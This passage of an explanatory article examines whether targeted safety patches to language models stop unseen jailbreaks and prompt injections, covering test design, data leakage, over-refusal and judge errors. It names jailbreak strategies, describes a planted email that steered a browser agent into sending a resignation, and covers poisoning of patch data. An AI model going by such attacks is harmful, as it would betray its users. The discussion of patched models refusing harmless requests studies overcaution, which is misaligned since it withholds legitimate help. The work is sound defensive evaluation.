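# Do targeted safety patches to AI models generalise to unseen attacks, or only overfit?

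## What is a safety patch, and what does it mean for one to overfit?

A safety patch is a targeted change that developers make to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or to the safeguards around it, after someone sees the model behave unsafely. The name comes from software engineering, where a patch is a small repair to a program already in use. Most AI safety patches concern large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers train these networks by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that shape how the model behaves. They also use these models to build agents, which browse websites, read email and carry out other tasks for a user.

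Developers often patch a model against one of two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads during a task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares prompt injection to phishing, with the AI as the victim instead of a person. Researchers measure both by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unsafe behaviour.

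A patch that lowers this rate on the attacks its developers collected may do nothing against the next attack, or it may stop a range of attacks that nobody had yet tried. Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of how models learn to refuse and what a patch changes.

### How a language model comes to refuse

A model trained only to continue text has no settled habit of refusing. Developers instil one by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum:

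L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the desired reply becomes less probable under the model, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the total penalty. At α = 1 the model trains only on refusals, while lower values mix in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. Some developers instead use reinforcement learning, where an automatic check rewards acceptable replies.

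No training set can list every harmful request, so the method depends on the model extending its refusals from the listed requests to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this to the similarity between harmful prompts, which means that training on some of them makes the model more likely to refuse the rest. The study also found that early in fine-tuning, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, tended to refuse harmless prompts as well.

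Much of that spread depends on features unrelated to harm. Xue and colleagues had another model remove the harmful part of each harmful request in a training set, then gave the harmless remainders to an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which lacked the usual refusals. It refused 3.6% of them. After fine-tuning on refusals alone it refused all of them, and with α at 0.2 it still refused 71%. Innocent phrases, such as a plain request for help, had become cues for refusal because they appeared alongside harmful words in the training data.

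Jailbreaks exploit the same dependence on resemblance to training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes many new attacks as pursuing a familiar harmful aim in an unfamiliar form, so that the input no longer resembles anything the safeguard was trained on.

### From observed failure to release

Ming and colleagues also document a complete patch cycle in commercial use at the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies. Sangfor's product is a guard classifier, a separate model that labels inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. From April to June 2026, the company patched the classifier whenever live traffic exposed a gap.

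A round begins when staff confirm a failure, either a new jailbreak technique or a harmful topic that the classifier does not cover. They write a diagnosis, which consists of a description of the failure and at least 30 examples. Language models expand the diagnosis into about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the harmless samples are innocent requests in the same unusual form, so that the classifier does not learn to treat the form itself as proof of harm. An automatic check sends faulty samples back for repair, then keeps every sample that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus a fraction of the easy ones.

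Sangfor then trains a new classifier on the data from all rounds so far and retests it. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when attacks get through and when the classifier blocks harmless requests. Sangfor releases the new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process. The system resolved 14 of 15 new threats this way. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, which then went to the human team.

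Larger developers run a similar loop with outside testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes rounds in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, probed prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. This work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to ordinary product engineering, others to changes in policy enforcement or further classifier training.

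The more broadly developers diagnose a failure, the broader the fix they attempt. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both a narrow fix and a broad one. Government testers found that a false note claiming human review could get content past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also used encoding to build a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. Anthropic responded by restructuring the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness rather than only that exploit. It gave no success rates for either fix, so the paper doesn't show whether the second achieved its broader aim.

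Known failures may also go unpatched. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026), an evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unmodified on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a 100% success rate. When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, later patches cannot reach the copies already downloaded.

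### Where a patch acts

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts defences by the stage at which they intervene. A defence can screen the input, add to the model's standing instructions, change its weights, steer the output as the model produces it, or filter the finished reply, and patches act at the same stages.

The simplest safety patch is a pattern rule, which blocks any input containing a given pattern of characters. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such rules from a few recorded jailbreaks and revise them until they caught the known attacks without blocking a fixed set of harmless prompts. These rules take little compute and are easy to inspect. But they match only wording, and in that experiment their effectiveness fell more than a retrained classifier's when the attacks changed form.

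A developer can patch a model without changing it by adding a sentence or two to the system prompt, the text placed ahead of every conversation. The addition might be a warning to disregard commands in web pages. A learned prefix works similarly but uses trained numbers instead of words. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) puts a short block of these numbers in front of each input and leaves the model's weights frozen, which adds only 0.003% to the parameters of a Llama 2 model.

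Guard classifiers sit outside the model and can be far smaller; Sangfor's has 1.7 billion parameters. They are useful for patching because developers can update them quickly when a new attack appears, which is partly why OpenAI runs automated monitors alongside safety training.

Some patches fine-tune the model, which changes its weights. When the training examples pair attacks with the desired responses, this is called adversarial training. Xu and colleagues count fine-tuning among the most common defences in the literature. It is popular because a fine-tuned model needs no extra components when it is used. However, each model must be trained separately, which takes computing power and carefully chosen data.

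### A real patch: the Atlas update

Developers often combine several of these. In December 2025, OpenAI released a security update for the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The agent can view pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that a new class of prompt injections, found by the company's automated testing, prompted the update.

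The testing tool was a language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. It drafted an injection and sent it to a simulator, which returned a full record of how the agent would reason and act in response. The tool revised and retested the injection several times before settling on a final attack. In OpenAI's demonstration, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

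OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks, prioritising those that currently succeeded, and strengthened the safeguards around it. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after these changes. It also wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Six months later, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that researchers at LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails, which supports that prediction.

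That counts against the December patch only to the extent that the LayerX attack resembled the class of attacks OpenAI had trained against. If the attack was a reworded version of those, the patch had overfitted to its training examples, but if it used a different strategy, the patch may have done what OpenAI built it to do.

### Overfitting

In statistics, a model overfits when it fits peculiarities of the observed cases that do not recur in new ones. For example, a curve bent to pass through every point on a graph also fits the measurement errors, so it predicts new points badly. A safety patch can overfit in the same way. Suppose most of the recorded attacks came from one online forum and shared a turn of phrase. A classifier retrained on them may rely on that phrase, and would then block the recorded attacks but miss the same trick worded differently.

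Overfitting, in the narrow sense, is the gap between a patch's performance on the observed cases and its performance on fresh cases from the same source. But attackers change their methods, often because of the patch, so a patch can do well on fresh cases of the old attack and still fail on a modified one. Writers on AI security tend to call this overfitting too, although it is a different failure and more data of the old kind will not necessarily fix it. A narrow patch is not always bad. If it is meant to repair one known vulnerability, it is overfitted only if it fails against other ways of exploiting that vulnerability. It is misleading, however, to present such a patch as protection against vulnerabilities in general.

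### Five levels of test

Suppose a developer records 200 attempts to jailbreak a chat model by wrapping harmful requests in fictional stories, and 120 of them (60%) succeed. The developer fine-tunes a guard classifier on all 200 attempts, then tests the patched system in five ways. For simplicity, assume that every kind of attack below also succeeds 60% of the time against the unpatched system.

| Test (all figures invented) | Success before | Success after | Reduction |
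|---|---|---|---|
| The same 200 prompts | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Fresh prompts, same strategy: new stories around new requests | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Unseen variant: the fiction becomes a stage play in another language | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Unseen family: no fiction at all, the request is in code | 60% | 58% | 3% |
| Adaptive attack: the attacker works on the patched system and learns from its replies | 60% | 60% | 0% |

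The last column is the proportion by which the patch lowered the rate. The patch is the same in every row, but it works in the first and not in the last. A developer who reports that the patch eliminated the recorded jailbreaks and a critic who reports that the model is as easy to break as before can therefore both be right.

The test in the first row confirms only that the patch was applied, since a list of 200 forbidden texts would score just as well. The second row tests for overfitting in the narrow sense. Peng and colleagues ran the tests in the second and third rows. After a defence had adapted to a few examples of a strategy, they tried the strategy on new harmful requests and then tried a modified form of it. For attacks that hide a request in code, the modified form used a different code. They call the test with modified strategies "out-of-distribution", but it differs from the fourth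 row because the defence had seen at least one example of every strategy in the test.

The Sangfor record gives some real figures for the fourth row. The last of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail was a jailbreak technique based on mathematical symbols. The original classifier scored 58 on it. Five rounds of patching against other threats, two of them jailbreak techniques, gave some protection but raised the score only to 69. The round aimed at the technique itself then raised it to 97.

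Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) provides a measurement for the fifth row. It found that a later version of DeepSeek's model was substantially safer than its predecessor, but that adaptive jailbreaks lowered the later version's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails recovered 18 to 47 of those points, depending on the kind of risk.

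The border between the third and fourth rows depends partly on how finely one sorts attacks into families, which are sets of attacks that share one strategy. Xu and colleagues divide jailbreaks into seven types by their main mechanism. Under a finer scheme, some attacks they would treat as variants would count as new families, and the same test result would sound more impressive.

### Refusing everything

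If the developer in the invented example had made the model refuse every request, all five rows would read 0%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) points out that a drop in attack success means nothing unless one also knows how much it increased over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* gives the example of a question about where to "shoot a good photo", which a model might refuse because it shares a verb with a question about shooting a person.

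A safety patch can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their uncensored Llama 3 on refusals of harmful requests, together with about 22,000 general harmless examples. Attack success on one set of harmful prompts fell from 80% to 0%, but refusals of school mathematics problems rose from 0% to 96%. When they replaced the general examples with 248 harmless ones built from the stripped-down training requests, attack success was 3% and the model refused only 1% of the mathematics problems. It still refused 56% of another set of harmless prompts, so even with the better training mix, part of the model's safety came from refusing too much.

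Over-refusal can also hide the need for a patch. Before Sangfor patched its classifier against role-play jailbreaks, the classifier already caught 97.4% of the attacks, so a test using only attacks would have suggested that it needed no repair. But it also blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play. The patch cut that to 1.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose only slightly, to 97.7%.

Each row of the table therefore also needs the refusal rate on harmless prompts before and after the patch. That rate depends heavily on which prompts are used. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared 1,000 everyday safe queries with 200 safe ones that contain sensitive words, and found that over-refusal was consistently worse on the second set. Defences built on rule-based checks were the most prone to over-refusal. The rate before the patch is needed to judge the patch's effect. One model in *Locating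 and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* refused 32% of harmless prompts both with and without its new safeguard.

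## How can a test show whether a patch works on attacks it was not built from?

Nobody can test a patch on attacks that do not exist yet, so testers usually leave a known kind of attack out when building the patch, then test the patch on that kind as if it were new. This works only if no information about the omitted attacks influences the patch, and many of the steps below guard against such leaks.

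### Hiding a whole family

The developer first freezes the patch, so that its rules, weights and settings stay the same throughout the test. If someone tightens a filter after seeing which test attacks got through, those attacks become part of the data the patch was built from.

The developer also divides the recorded attacks by family instead of by individual prompt. Suppose the records cover five families: fiction, computer code, translation, persuasion and false claims of authority. In leave-one-family-out testing, the developer builds the patch from four families, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each family has been left out once. This produces five success rates, which are worth reporting separately because a patch can have a good average even if it does nothing against one family.

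This tests a method of making patches rather than a single patch, because each round produces a slightly different one. The version that developers release will usually have learned from all five families, so testing it on unseen attacks requires a family discovered after they froze it. Fomin (2026) notes in *When Benchmarks Lie* that retraining a simple classifier takes minutes per round, but that repeating the process could require a prohibitive amount of computation where each round needs heavy fine-tuning.

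The result can depend heavily on how the test prompts are chosen. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, fine-tuned a small language model to label prompts as harmless or malicious. When Akhi set aside a random tenth of the training prompts as a test, the classifier labelled every one correctly. Akhi then used a test set whose attacks came mostly from three types missing from the training data: encoded text, instructions broken into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, and labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66%. The classifier still caught all the attacks of familiar types but only 18% of the encoded ones. Neither more training data of the old kinds nor a larger model consistently helped. Akhi generated these prompts from templates, so the drop might be larger or smaller with real attacks. The classifier caught 22% of 60 human-written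 injections from a public collection.

### How near-duplicates leak

Attack collections contain many near-copies, because one template can carry hundreds of requests. Suppose the 200 fictional-story jailbreaks in the earlier example came from ten story templates with 20 different requests each. If the developer sets aside 20 prompts at random for testing, each will share a template with about 17 training prompts, and a classifier can pass the test by memorising the ten stories. In Akhi's random split, 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

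Removing exact duplicates does not stop leakage between training and test sets. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that one public set of recorded jailbreaks repeated the same underlying request with different endings, and built a replacement with 850 distinct requests. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of an attack detector, takes its headline scores from an ordinary random split. To measure how much leakage inflates those scores, it runs a second split that groups prompts if they derive from the same original or share most of their text, and keeps each group entirely in either the training set or the test set.

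Prompts can carry signs of the dataset they came from even when no two of them look alike. Fomin gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read each prompt. The classifiers were scored by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. For a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time from training, which means the classifier misranked about 9% of attack-harmless pairs instead of 0.4%. Across the four models in the main comparison, AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

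One likely reason is that many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to do exactly this, and it was right 96.6% of the time. However, removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the detection score, so Fomin does not claim that these features caused the drop.

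Holding out a family does not always lower the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used a leave-one-family-out test on AdvGuard, a detector for attacks that try to make a model reveal its system prompt. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from the held-out families, with no false alarms. It may have learned what these attacks have in common, which would be easier here than in Akhi's test because all four families pursue the same goal. But the study held out only families of attacks, and split its harmless prompts by fixed proportions. If the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same sources, a detector that recognised those sources and flagged everything else would also have scored almost perfectly. A stricter test would also hold out some sources of harmless prompts.

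### Comparing the same attempts before and after

A test needs to run the hidden family of attacks on the unpatched system too, because a low success rate after the patch could mean that the model had resisted those attacks all along. ProtectAI v2, a public injection detector, caught all 300 of Akhi's encoded attacks without any training on Akhi's data, probably because its own training had covered similar ones.

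The comparison is most informative when both versions face the same attempts. Suppose that out of 200 attempts from a hidden family, 120 succeed before the patch and 108 after it, a fall from 60% to 54%. If these figures came from two separate sets of attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. If both versions faced the same attempts, the developer can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the attempts whose outcome changed. Suppose 20 stopped working and 8 started working. If the patch had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

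The patch may have caused the 8 new successes, since a patch can create weaknesses as well as fix them. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some outcomes would change even if the developer ran the unpatched model twice. Small tests cannot distinguish these two explanations. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested a defence that rewords each input before the model answers it. On one model, Mistral-7B, successful attacks rose from 10 to 12 out of 20, a difference they considered too small to support a strong claim.

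### Over-refusal at a fixed threshold

A guard classifier typically scores each input and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless requests, so a developer who lowers it between testing the unpatched and patched versions can make a useless patch look effective. *Gate AI* uses one threshold, chosen to keep false alarms at or below 1%, for all 16 of its benchmarks. When a patch changes the scale of the scores, the developer can instead use a separate set of harmless prompts to set each version's threshold so that both versions block the same share.

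Over-refusal varies with the kind of text. At the same threshold, Fomin's Llama-based classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of one set of harmless instructions but 17.4% of a set of ordinary emails. A test should therefore include some harmless prompts that look like the hidden attacks.

In Akhi's work, a patch that seemed to generalise had taught the classifier to treat encoding itself as an attack, the mistake that Sangfor's harmless counterparts are meant to prevent. Adding just 24 examples of encoded and broken-up attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5%, and the gain held for templates that the classifier had never seen. Akhi then tried new encodings and layouts, each carrying either a malicious instruction or a harmless one. The patch raised the share of encoded attacks caught from 23% to 96%, but cut the share of harmless encoded prompts let through from 92% to 9%.

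### How many attempts are enough?

Even if 100 attempts from a hidden family all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. This drops to 5% when p is about 3%, so at 95% confidence the developer can rule out only rates above about 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

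| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The last column gives the chance of at least one success in K attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the success rate per attempt. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through.

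The table assumes independent attempts. A hundred rewordings of one template tend to succeed or fail together, so they support a much weaker conclusion than a hundred unrelated attacks.

Requests also differ in how often the model complies with them. One model might comply with each harmful request 1% of the time, while another always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest. Attacks on either model succeed 1% of the time on average. But if an attacker tries each request 100 times, the first model will comply at least once with about 63% of the requests, and the second with only 1%.

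Real models show a similar effect. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak. When they sent each request once, the model complied with none. When they sent each one 100 times, an automatic judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests, and an informal manual check found about 42%. A patch that seems to remove a behaviour may only have made it rarer, which a test with one attempt per request cannot detect.

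### Average and worst-case rates

An average success rate is the share of attacks in a given mix that get through. Even within one family of attacks, it can be far below the worst-case rate, which measures what a persistent attacker can achieve by trying different versions until one works. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested two kinds of jailbreak under many settings, using 100 harmful requests. The last column below counts the requests for which at least one setting worked.

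| Attack and target | Settings tried | Average success | Best single setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks refined by another language model, on Mistral-7B | 9 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| Encoded requests, on Mistral-7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoded requests, on Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% |

In the Llama row, even if a patch completely blocked the best setting, the other settings would still work on at least 26 of the 100 requests. This is why Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish the average, best and combined rates together. Even the combined rate covers only a fixed list of attacks, and an adaptive attacker can invent others.

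A comparison can also go wrong when one side gets more attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 attempts per request, while the rival's figure came from a single final reply. In their own experiment, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues repeated plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with its replies made more random, and got an 83% success rate. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

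Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the attack settings can reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time and a fictional-scenario attack 32%. After they limited both to five candidate replies and cut the rewriting attack to a single line of search, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack's rose to 66%. If a developer tests a patched model with a smaller attack budget than the unpatched one, the success rate could fall in the same way even if the patch has not made the model safer.

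### When a test set wears out

A hidden family is no longer fully hidden once the developer has used its results to revise the patch. The next score partly reflects what the developer learned from the last one. This can happen even if no test prompt enters the training data, because choosing between versions by their scores is enough. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless patches, testing each on 100 attack attempts that succeed 60% of the time. Random variation will typically shift each measured success rate by about five points, and the lowest of the 20 will be around 51%. A developer who keeps that version will report a nine-point improvement that would not appear on fresh attempts.

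Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that makes it safer to reuse hidden data. The analyst can use the hidden data only through the algorithm. When the analyst requests a figure, such as a classifier's accuracy, Thresholdout computes it on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals very little about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the hidden figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. The guarantee applies to fresh cases from the same source as the hidden data, so it covers overfitting in the narrow sense but not performance on a new attack family.

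Reusing a test did less harm than many had feared in the best-known check, on image recognition. Researchers had tested classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models kept almost the same order, and gains on the old test corresponded to slightly larger gains on the new one. If years of reuse had caused the drop, later gains on the old test should have brought smaller gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

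The ImageNet evidence is only partly reassuring for safety patches. ImageNet researchers used test scores to choose between models, but patch developers often train on the failures that a test reveals. Attackers can also adapt to a patch, whereas photographs do not change in response to a better classifier. It is safest to hold back at least one attack family for the final test, and to replace it once its results have influenced a patch.

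### Deciding what counts as a success

All these rates depend on a judge, the person or program that decides whether each reply was harmful. Niloy and Rahaman used a language model to classify seven models' replies to the same 250 attack prompts. The overall attack success rate was 29.1% if partly harmful replies were counted and 2.6% if only fully harmful ones were. They have not yet validated this judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

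Judges that only look for set phrases can greatly overcount successful attacks. Niloy and Rahaman also used a program that looked for standard refusal phrases. By its count, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 40.8% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which made the newer model look much less safe. With the language-model judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The program had missed dozens of refusals because they contained curly apostrophes and its list had only straight ones. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks, one of which translated requests into less common languages. That attack had the highest success rate of the eight (96.0%) with a phrase-matching judge, but the lowest (2.7%) with a language model that followed a scoring guide. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English.

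The test requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of "harmful" prompts and found that only one of ten about political activities clearly broke the policy it was supposed to violate. If a patch makes a model refuse the other nine, the test may count over-refusal as added safety.

Studies disagree about how good automatic judges are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels, and the best one matched the labels on 92.3% of replies in one dataset and 95.2% in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels and found that its four judges did little better than chance. HarmBench, a classifier included in both studies, matched the human labels on 88% of replies in Mu's first dataset, but on only 45% to 58% of two models' replies to direct requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.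 Much of the difference probably arises because *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and left the hard cases.

Hard cases matter most when an attack makes many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. The best judge in Mu's study wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first dataset as successful. If such errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would have a 99.7% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this inflation in an attack that samples many replies. On one model, the attack had the highest success rate of those compared, but the lowest after the study corrected for false alarms.

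Judge errors can also create a difference between two equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

measured rate = h · a + f · (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, h is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

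A patch could create the same false difference by changing the style of a model's replies. To correct for this, a developer can have people label a sample of replies from the patched and unpatched versions, estimate h and f separately for each, and solve the formula for the true rate: a = (measured rate − f) / (h − f). In the example, h is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the first system, and h is 0.90 and f is 0.30 for the second, so the corrected rate is 50% for both.

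## Do added rules, filters and updated classifiers stop new attacks?

Rules, filters and guard classifiers often stop reworked versions of the attacks in their training data, but they do much worse against unfamiliar strategies. The main exceptions are systems whose developers varied the training data widely or changed the classifier's inputs. Most of the evidence is about guard classifiers.

### Patching from a single example

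In 2024, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark that measures how well a developer can patch a system after seeing only a few successful jailbreaks. They tested the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with the classifier Llama Guard 2 screening its inputs.

The benchmark covers six jailbreak strategies. An attacker can have another language model reword a request until it works, hide the request in a writing or coding task, ask the model to give warnings instead of refusals, fill the prompt with examples of compliance, build up to the request over several turns, or encode it. Peng and colleagues ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to collect examples for the patches. They then tested the patches on the same strategy with 100 different requests, and on a modified form of it with another 100.

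A single example gives a classifier little to learn from, so the researchers used a language model to generate more. The model summarised the strategy behind each recorded jailbreak, then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers built five kinds of patch from the recorded jailbreaks, the imitations and ordinary harmless prompts.

| Patch | How it works | Result |
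|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Retrains the guard classifier on the examples | Best on observed strategies and on variants |
| Pattern rules | Block any input that matches a pattern of characters | Nearly as good on observed strategies, but much weaker on variants |
| Similarity classifier | Sorts prompts by a numerical summary of their meaning | Also lost much of its effect on variants |
| Guard with examples | Shows the guard the five known attacks most like the new input | Lost less on variants |
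| Added reminder | Appends text that reminds the main model of its principles | Sometimes did better on variants |

With one recorded example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut attack success by 99.6% on the observed strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. That left the observed strategies with 0.4% of their original success rate and the unseen variants with 6.4% of theirs, a share about 16 times as large.

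Much of this improvement came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard without them, repeating the recorded jailbreaks to keep the dataset the same size, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Since the datasets were the same size, the improvement must have come from the variety of the data, even though many of the imitations did not faithfully reproduce the strategy or the request. The pattern rules and the similarity classifier gained less, with attack success falling by about half, and the added reminder hardly improved.

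Each patch drew on every strategy in the test, so the benchmark includes no unseen family of attacks. Peng and colleagues chose the six strategies and designed the variants themselves, and some variants were close to the originals. For the strategy that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, the variant contained more examples. The 93.6% therefore measures protection against modest changes to a known attack.

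The evidence on over-refusal is weaker still. All five patches made the system refuse more harmless prompts. The fine-tuned guard added very few refusals, but Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep refusals at their previous level. They also took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, a public collection of people's queries to ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that this probably helped. Because these were ordinary queries, the test would probably have missed a guard that had learned to block all encoded text, as Akhi's classifier did.

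### What one patch does for the next threat

Ming and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on unseen families. They retested every version of Sangfor's classifier on all six threats they describe in detail, including those that no patch had yet addressed. Three of the six are jailbreak techniques, and three are harmful topics the original classifier had not learned. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

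| Threat, in the order Sangfor patched them | Original classifier | Just before its own patch | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

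A threat's own patch raised its score by 11 to 74 points. For the last five threats, all the earlier patches together had added only 3 to 11. But the patches did carry over to other versions of the same technique. Ming and colleagues recreated a published attack for each of the three jailbreak techniques and kept these attacks out of training. The classical-Chinese patch raised the score on the published version from 75 to 94, the role-play patch from 89 to 98, and the mathematical patch from 77 to 92. In RapidResponseBench, patches also worked well on variants.

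It is easier to show that a filter can be updated quickly than that the update will stop new kinds of attack. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised 100 harmful requests in three ways. A version of Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised ones. They then built a small classifier that flags inputs unlike its training data and learns from them. They tried it on ten types of attack, and it typically reached its best performance on a type after two updates, each based on a single prompt. But they tested each update only on fresh attacks of the same type, which doesn't show whether learning one type helps with another. They also didn't include harmless prompts in the same unusual forms, so a classifier that blocked everything unusual would have done just as well.

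A system that updates only when an input looks unusual can also miss threats that look normal. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats, it never updated on either kind of misinformation, because the text resembled ordinary traffic. It scored 19 on territorial misinformation.

Learning from live attacks also gives attackers some influence over the training data. *Rapid Poison* found that attackers can corrupt the examples a language model generates in Peng and colleagues' method. The updated classifier may then block harmless prompts or miss jailbreaks, including those that use strategies in its training data. Corrupting 1% of the data reversed nearly all the decisions the attack targeted. This risk is one reason Sangfor still has a person confirm each failure before the system learns from it.

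### Public benchmarks and newly written prompts

Developers often choose a guard classifier by its score on public benchmarks, but that score may be a poor guide to how well it handles new attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

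These gaps can be misleading because the two sets contain different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both. The last column below uses Young's published totals to estimate how many of the harmful public prompts each guard caught.

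| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% |
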